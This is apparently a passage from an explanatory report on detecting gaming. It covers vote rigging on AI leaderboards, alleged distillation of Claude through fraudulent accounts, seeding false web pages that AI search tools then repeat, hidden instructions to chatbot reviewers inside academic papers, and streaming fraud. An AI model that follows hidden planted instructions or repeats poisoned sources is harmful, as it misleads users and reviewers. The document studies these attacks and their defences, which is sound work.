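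- Each extra diagnosis raises the payment, by an amount that stays constant or shrinks.
- An honest report costs nothing, and the cost of exaggeration rises faster and faster.
- The true rate of illness depends only on the patients' characteristics.
- The data include every characteristic that affects both who insures a patient and whether the patient gets the diagnosis.
- Any type of patient could be with any insurer.
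- The recorded diagnosis is the one that the patient's actual insurer chose to report.

The method also treats any difference that remains between similar patients as gaming. This is a strong assumption, because an insurer whose doctors screen thoroughly will find more real diabetes and could rank as a worse offender than one whose doctors screen carelessly.

### Simulated insurers and real Medicare records

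The researchers tested the ranking on 20 simulated insurers with 500 patients each. An auditor who checked seven insurers at random would find, on average, 35% of the five worst offenders. When patients differed a lot between insurers, the best causal method found 86% of them and a standard detector of unusual records found 52%. Ranking by reported illness alone could do worse than chance, because the insurers most willing to game had the healthiest patients.

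When all the insurers had similar patients, the causal method did no better than the detector of unusual records. The simulated data met the causal assumptions by design, so the test shows that the method can work when they hold, but not how often they hold in practice.

Private insurers' claims were hard to get, so for a real case Chang and colleagues used the records of 37,893 people in the part of Medicare that pays hospitals and doctors directly for each service. They grouped the providers by state and compared how often similar patients received a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, so the result ranks American states rather than companies.

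Nobody knew the correct order of the states, so the researchers looked for correlations with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which earlier researchers had suspected of driving upcoding. But the correlations were weak. The strongest was 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the correlation with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals was 0.27 (p = 0.053). With 104 statistics, chance alone would produce about five p-values below 0.05.

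Another problem with the Medicare case is that the researchers used diagnoses from 2018 to judge how ill each patient was, and providers may have exaggerated those too. A state with a lot of upcoding in 2018 would then appear to have sicker patients, which would make its high rate in 2019 look partly justified.

Someone comes top of a ranking even when nobody cheats, so a top rank doesn't prove cheating. Chang and colleagues suggest first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results. They warn that some of those it flags will have less power than others to defend themselves.

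### Votes on AI leaderboards

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that users prefer model i to model j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_i − Q_j)/s)),

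where Q_i and Q_j are the two models' scores and s sets the scale. Two models with equal scores each win half the time. AI companies use the ranking in their marketing, so they have a reason to want a better place.

Anonymity should stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that it offers little protection. A simple classifier that counted words could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then simulated an attacker who used such a classifier and voted for the model whenever it seemed to appear. They added these votes to a copy of Arena's historical records, about 1.7 million votes, and never touched the live site. Some of the results were:

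| Starting rank | Final rank | Votes for the model | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129 | 128 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129 | 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because most comparisons don't include the chosen model. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their results, raising the fourth-ranked model to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125.

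*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can waste fewer prompts by also voting in comparisons that don't include the target model. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can still help the target. In simulations on about 1.7 million votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

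*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. The attacker in this study voted in every comparison, so these figures are more comparable to the number of prompts in Huang and colleagues' study than to the number of votes. On that basis the two studies roughly agree, since 18,000 prompts for one place is about 1% of 1.7 million, and fewer than 2,000 votes for two or three places is less than about 2% of 100,000.

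The number of votes needed to move a model up grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. If that pattern continues, moving up two or three places on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, could take up to 100,000 votes.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to move in the rankings were those just below a cluster with slightly higher scores. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research from MIT and IBM in which removing 0.003% of the ratings changed which model came first. When scores are this close, a change in rank is poor evidence that anyone has manipulated the votes.

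### Comparing an account with ordinary voters

Arena can look for manipulation in each account's voting record instead. Huang and colleagues propose a likelihood test, which calculates

T = −2 ln[P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(x_n)],

where P(x₁) is the probability that an ordinary user would have cast the account's first vote, and so on. T is high if the account has cast many unlikely votes. The operator simulates a large number of ordinary voting records and works out what share of them have a T at least as high. If the share is below 1%, the test flags the account.

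Suppose an account votes in ten comparisons, and in each of them 80% of users prefer the stronger model. An ordinary user will pick the weaker one about twice. If the account picks it five times, the test does not flag the account, because about 3.3% of ordinary users would pick the weaker model at least that often. At six times, the share falls to 0.6% and the test flags the account.

The test is designed to flag at most 1% of honest accounts, but Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users. The real share of honest accounts flagged might be higher, because the test assumes all honest users have the same preferences. Someone who writes only in Hungarian, or who always wants a short answer, may have good reasons to disagree with the majority.

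Attackers can also learn to vote like ordinary users. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but it failed against attackers who followed the public ranking in those comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing scores with small random errors, because attackers who copy the published ranking will then copy its errors, while honest voters will not.

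Larger errors make attackers easier to catch but also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. They would be especially awkward for Arena, because it states in its policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard using its open ranking code and released data.

Min and colleagues also tested the likelihood test and found that it detected some of their attacks. But when an attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The researchers also tried discarding votes that strongly contradicted the existing scores. Even with the strictest version of this filter, their best attacks still gained at least six places. Such a filter also discards honest votes that contradict the scores, which would make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

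Fleisig and colleagues point out that a person can manipulate a leaderboard with honest votes, by choosing prompts that suit one model and then voting for the better answer. In their simulation, prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. A test for unusual votes would not detect this. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight.

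### Making votes expensive

Since no test catches everyone, Huang and colleagues also consider how to make an attack cost more. They estimate the total cost as

⌈N/m⌉a + Nb + d,

where N is the number of prompts, m is the number allowed per account, a is the cost of an account, b is the cost of each prompt, and d is the one-off cost of building the classifier. The brackets mean that the number of accounts is rounded up. Without any defences, the attacker pays little more than d, which was about $440.

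If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare new ones and train the classifier on them, which would cost about $2.20 per prompt. The 18,000 prompts that moved a model from fifth to fourth would then cost about $40,000. If the site also limited each account to 100 prompts, the attacker would need 180 accounts, which methods for detecting coordinated groups might catch.

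At the time of Huang and colleagues' study, Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and a system to detect malicious users, and it was adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. Arena told the researchers that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because a successful attacker would try to avoid notice.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no new defence against manipulated votes between late April and late October 2026, although an operator may prefer not to announce one. It does record that Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, after an experiment that turned 10% of these chats into comparisons between two random models. Arena adjusted the scores for two biases in the new votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

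Arena made this change to collect more votes, which should also reduce the effect of each manipulated vote. But people vote differently in the middle of a conversation, so a likelihood test based on older votes could wrongly flag their votes as manipulation.

### Copying an AI model through thousands of accounts

AI companies also search their logs for coordinated accounts, often to stop competitors from copying their models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It gives these details:

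| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | coordinated timing, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as when and from where someone sent it. Anthropic also compared network addresses and looked for very similar prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times and concentrated on one skill, such as coding. One typical prompt is a request for a careful data analysis. It would look harmless in a single account, and the average account made only about 670 exchanges.

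Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The accused companies wanted Claude's answers, not a better score or a more favourable decision for anyone. Copying an answer does not make it less accurate than one given to an honest customer, so copying a model is different from gaming it. The fraudulent accounts did, however, game the decision about whom to accept as a customer. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and the accounts hid who was using them.

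Anthropic has responded with new detection software and stricter checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying without making them worse for customers.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures because it has not published the logs, the detection rules or an error rate. Publishing the logs would expose customers' prompts, and publishing the rules would help people evade detection. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The company does not explain how it separated the two, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 million exchanges might belong to ordinary customers.

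Fortune (2026) reported the figures as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time of its article. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. This gives some support to Anthropic's account of DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

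### Checking the results

Of the three designs, the insurance ranking is the easiest to check. The government could audit the ten highest-ranked insurers and ten chosen at random, and see whether the first group had more false diagnoses. If it did, the ranking would be useful for choosing which insurers to audit, even if some of its assumptions were wrong. Each insurer would still need its own audit before anyone could accuse it of fraud.

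In the leaderboard simulations, the researchers know which votes are dishonest, so they can measure how many an attacker needs and how many a test catches. They cannot tell from simulations how many dishonest votes the real leaderboard contains. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate the live rankings, but they recommend that somebody test them. Arena could allow a supervised attack and remove its votes before they affected the published scores.

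Anthropic's count is the only one of the three that describes large-scale activity on a live service. An outside auditor could make it more credible by confidentially examining random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts and publishing the share of each sample that appeared fraudulent.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

All of these methods require someone to read records that people may have expected to stay private. Chang and colleagues needed the ages and diagnoses of thousands of patients, none of whom was under suspicion, to investigate the providers who treated them.

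Logins make it harder to open many accounts on a leaderboard, but they also link a person's prompts to an email address or phone number. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, LMArena shared users' conversations with companies testing unreleased models, after using software to remove personal information. Such software can miss details that identify someone only in context, such as a description of an unusual job.

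To find the same prompt in hundreds of accounts, an AI company has to compare what its customers write, including business plans and medical questions. It can reduce the intrusion by first looking at metadata, such as timing and payments, and reading prompts only from groups of accounts that already look suspicious. But Anthropic says it used metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the same records could identify an honest customer with a good reason to stay anonymous. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so a customer it wrongly flagged could come under suspicion elsewhere without knowing why.

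## Case reports from AI search, peer review and music streaming

AI search tools answer many questions by searching the web and summarising what they find, so anyone who can publish a page can try to change the answers other people get. A manipulator does not need an account on the tool, so the operator's logs will show only normal questions from ordinary users.

### An invented hot dog champion

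In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easy this was. He described the test in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his own website, which has few visitors, about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. It cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened and put him first, ahead of some real reporters who had given permission and others he had made up.

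Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes how a writer spent 20 minutes on a false article about being a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host searched for this topic herself, and Google's AI Overview described two of the officers he had invented. Her result is a small piece of confirmation from someone other than Germain.

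According to Germain, the companies replied that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He thinks they may have a stronger reason to fix it than search engines once had. Section 230, an American law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose own tool writes the false statement.

Few people would ask about hot dogs, so the test did no harm. Germain says he also found companies influencing answers about health and personal finance. In one case, an AI tool's information about a medical product came from a fake study a company had put online.

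### Why thinly covered questions are easy to manipulate

An AI tool can answer a common question from its training data. Futurism points out that Germain's trick works on questions the training data do not cover, because the tool then has to search online.

If the tool summarizes the ten most relevant pages, a false page about Plato would have to displace one of a vast number of honest pages, and the other nine would still contradict it. A false page about journalists who eat hot dogs has no such competition, because nobody was searching for the topic and so nobody else had a reason to write about it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line.

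Some questions that few web pages cover matter a great deal to the person asking. Germain advises against relying on AI for product recommendations, recent news or information about local businesses. Only a few pages may discuss a new product or a small law firm, and its owner may have written most of them.

Researchers at Fudan University in China tested this kind of manipulation more systematically in the spring of 2026. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes their study. The researchers first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded which sites each tool cited. For every tool, at least six of the ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users.

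The researchers then used ordinary accounts to publish posts on nine such sites. The posts covered three topics:

- a made-up concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol"
- a made-up keyboard
- whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, which people were already discussing online.

Each post contained invented names and numbers that the researchers could recognise in an answer. Before posting, they checked that none of the tools gave an informative answer about the two made-up topics. They then asked every tool the same five questions about each topic every day for a week.

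Eight of the ten tools cited the posts about the made-up concept. These included all four tools that the researchers classed as serving the English-language web:

| Tool | Answers that linked to a post | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 6% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 10% |

The figures start from the first day each tool cited a post, which makes slower tools look easier to manipulate than they were. ChatGPT's 20 answers cover four days of questions, which suggests that it cited nothing for the first three days. Over the whole week, its share would be about 7 in 35, or 20%.

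An answer can also link to the posts without passing on the false claim. Perplexity did this 13 times, repeating none of the invented details. Some of those answers may have been vague or told the user to be sceptical.

The tools rarely cited the posts on the other two topics. Perplexity cited the posts about programmers in four of its 35 answers, and the other three tools in the table never did. None of the four tools cited the posts about the keyboard.

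The programmer posts may have failed because existing pages crowded them out. It is harder to explain why the keyboard posts failed, since no honest pages about that keyboard existed. Questions about it may have brought up pages about real keyboards instead. But the three topics differed in subject, competition and type of question, so the test cannot separate these explanations.

The researchers then tested ten more made-up topics. For nine of them, at least one of the ten tools gave a citation or invented detail. A lack of competing pages therefore seems to help a false claim a lot, but it does not guarantee success.

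### Sellers on a health forum

In the Fudan tests, Google AI and Grok cited Reddit more than any other site. Reddit was also one of the harder places to post, because it restricts accounts that have not built up a good record and its moderators delete many posts.

*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been secretly posting there so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for unapproved uses or on the grey market.

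The moderators responded by banning new posts about both types of product. This also stopped honest members from starting discussions about them, which hurt the forum rather than the chatbots' operators.

Moderators are well placed to recognise spam on their own forum, but they cannot see how often a chatbot repeats it. Manipulation was also only part of their problem, as they blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy AI use on the forum too.

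A small amount of planted text may be enough. In another 404 Media article two weeks later, Koebler quotes researchers who found that just 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could make AI agents produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently".

### When optimisation becomes deception

"Answer engine optimisation" is marketers' term for trying to appear in chatbots' answers. Some of it is useful to everyone. For example, when a company replaces a vague product page with accurate specifications, the page becomes a better source and deserves to be cited more often.

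A list of the ten best accounting programs is less trustworthy when the company that wrote it ranks its own program first. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited such lists about 44% of the time when users asked for the best product in a category. He does not name the study, so the figure is hard to check.

Such a list can be honest, since the company may believe its program is the best and anyone reading the list on the company's website can see who wrote it. But if a chatbot repeats the ranking without naming the author, the opinion looks like neutral advice. A link to the source helps only if people follow it, and Germain says few do. The chatbot's operator could remove much of the deception by having the answer state that the ranking comes from a seller.

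Naming the source does not help when the source is disguised. If a seller poses as a satisfied customer on a health forum, a reader who follows the link still does not learn who wrote the post. An invented study is worse because its author has also made up the evidence.

### Google's policy and its limits

Google defines spam as techniques used to "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in Google Search to this definition as an example, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), which describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* adds that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into these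 responses.

Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers. It can rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results.

The policy allows paid publicity and writing with AI. A company may buy a link if the page's code marks it as sponsored or as one Google should not count. A site may publish AI-generated pages, but not large numbers of them made mainly to manipulate rankings. Both rules are easier to apply to extreme cases than to ordinary marketing, because purpose is hard to judge from a page. Germain's hot dog article would be an easy case, since he has publicly explained why he wrote it.

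These penalties apply only to Google's own results, so a site that Google has removed can still appear in another company's chatbot answers. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM* describes an apparent example, based on an article that an experimenter posted on LinkedIn in October 2026. In March he had filled a website with more than 50,000 pages of invented statistics, which cost him about $50 to generate.

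Google removed nearly all of the pages from its index within the first month. ChatGPT and other chatbots kept citing them for seven months, and ChatGPT sent more than 10,000 visits to the site. Banks, large companies and academic researchers also linked to it.

These figures are the experimenter's own. If they are right, closing the site now would not undo the damage, because someone who checks an invented statistic may find it on a bank's website and reasonably conclude that it is real.

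Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, told the BBC that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago, according to Futurism. This fits the contrast between Google and ChatGPT. Google has spent many years fighting search spam, and a newer search tool does not automatically benefit from that work.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In 2025, some academic papers were found to contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The researchers were trying to tell the AI tool what to conclude, whereas a false web page misleads it about the facts.

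Some peer reviewers may give the papers they are judging to a chatbot. An author can exploit this by hiding a request for a favourable review in text that software will read but people will not see. Website owners have long used the same trick on search engines. Google's policy lists white text on a white background and text with a font size of zero as examples of hidden text.

The policy allows text that only screen readers can detect if it is there to help blind users. A conference that scanned submissions for invisible text would need a similar exception to avoid accusing authors who had added descriptions of their figures for screen readers.

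Hidden instructions are unusually easy to prove because the text stays in a file that has the authors' names on it. A reader can often reveal white text by selecting the page with a mouse. But an operator who suspects a fake account has to infer who controls it from indirect evidence.

However, an instruction found in a paper may not have affected its reviews. It works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot, the chatbot follows the instruction, and the reviewer submits the result without noticing anything odd. If one reviewer in five relied on a chatbot and the instruction succeeded in half of those cases, it would affect one review in ten. A paper with three reviews would then have about a 27% chance of receiving at least one affected review.

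An instruction to recommend the paper benefits the author most when nobody discovers it. The author might defend it as a trap for lazy reviewers, but a trap could instead ask for a harmless, unusual phrase that would reveal the use of a chatbot, and the author could report any review that contained it.

Developers can also train models to ignore planted instructions, as they can for automated graders.

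### Automated listeners for AI-generated songs

On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, to 18 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), he had pleaded guilty in March to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He had used automated programs to play AI-generated songs on streaming services and collected the royalties. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) calls it the first federal criminal case of its kind and reports that Smith must pay back almost $8.1 million.

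Most of the detail comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith pleaded guilty to one of its three charges, so some of its claims remain allegations.

What he gamed was a simple scoring rule. A streaming service typically sets aside a share of its revenue for royalties and divides it in proportion to plays. If P is the amount set aside, S the number of real plays and F the number of fake ones, the person behind the fake plays receives

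P × F / (S + F).

Suppose the service sets aside $1 million for a month with 200 million real plays, so each play earns half a cent. If someone adds 2 million fake plays, they collect about $9,900, and a musician with a million real plays receives about $4,950 instead of $5,000. The loss to each musician is small enough to go unnoticed, so the victims are unlikely to report the fraud.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of his income. He had 1,040 automated accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, the accounts would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

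An account that plays 636 songs a day plays one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. No human listener does this, so a check on individual accounts could have detected this pattern. Smith guarded against checks on individual songs by spreading the plays over thousands of tracks, which required far more music than he owned.

From about 2018, the head of an AI music company provided Smith with thousands of AI-generated songs a week, which Smith released under made-up titles and artist names. Smith had previously used a music publicist's catalogue and tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. Cheap AI-generated songs let him run the scheme on a much larger scale, although the automated plays did not depend on generative AI.

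### Five years of warnings

Companies noticed signs of fraud early in the scheme. The indictment describes these events:

| Date | What the company or agency did | How Smith's side responded |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor warned that one song showed signs of streaming abuse | He denied any intention of fraud and asked for its release |
| October 2018 | The same distributor, after reports from several services, planned to withdraw his music | He denied it and asked how to appeal |
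| March 2019 | A streaming service told another distributor that it believed he had committed fraud | He denied it, then demanded proof and the return of his music |
| March and April 2023 | The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects royalties for songwriters, stopped his payments | His representatives said he had written the songs himself |
| 2024 | Federal prosecutors charged him | He pleaded guilty in 2026 |

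Smith continued the scheme after the warnings. In June 2019, three months after the streaming service accused him, he told his partners that the plays were earning about $110,000 a month. Each company could remove his music or withhold its own payments, but he could still use other services and distributors.

His replies also show why appeals are difficult to judge. He complained to the streaming service that "you have provided no proof to this claim" and that it had given him no chance to defend himself. An honest musician wrongly flagged by a detector might write the same letter. Answering with full details would help that musician, but it would also show a fraudster what to change.

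Smith's total plays were much more conspicuous than the plays of any one song. According to WFAE, prosecutors compared plays from YouTube Music family plans in April 2023 and found 81 million for Smith's AI-generated songs and 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue. Adding up plays by owner would have revealed the difference, and the methods used to find clusters of coordinated accounts could have been applied to the listeners.

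The indictment alleges that the fraud generated more than $10 million in royalties, and Smith boasted in an email of $12 million from 4 billion plays. The repayment is smaller than either figure. MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about* reports that prosecutors had asked for 46 months in prison, arguing that a lenient sentence would fail to deter others. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught, which can't be estimated from one conviction.

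### Attempts that nobody reports

Germain's hot dog test became public because he wanted attention for it, and Smith's operation became public because it grew to tens of millions of plays a month. A scheme a hundredth of that size might never attract a prosecutor's interest, and a company that had influenced a chatbot would have good reason to keep quiet.

Failed attempts are even less likely to become public. In one that did, Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article about a later contest, supposedly held in Paris, that put her first. The AI tool continued to name Germain as champion.

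Germain's explanation is that several other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. The operator might also have changed its system in the meantime, and one failed attempt isn't enough to determine the cause.

Case reports show that a manipulation worked at least once, but not how often it works. Ten published successes could come from twelve attempts or from ten thousand. Counting false answers wouldn't show how common manipulation is either, because AI tools also make mistakes when nobody is manipulating them. For example, Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on.

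The Fudan researchers reported their failures as well as their successes: 176 of 1,004 answers across all ten tools and three topics, or about 18%, linked to one of their posts. That rate applies to one set of posts in one week, and no one plants answers to most real questions, so it doesn't measure how often manipulation affects ordinary users. To measure that, an operator would have to draw a random sample of the questions people ask and trace the sources behind each answer.
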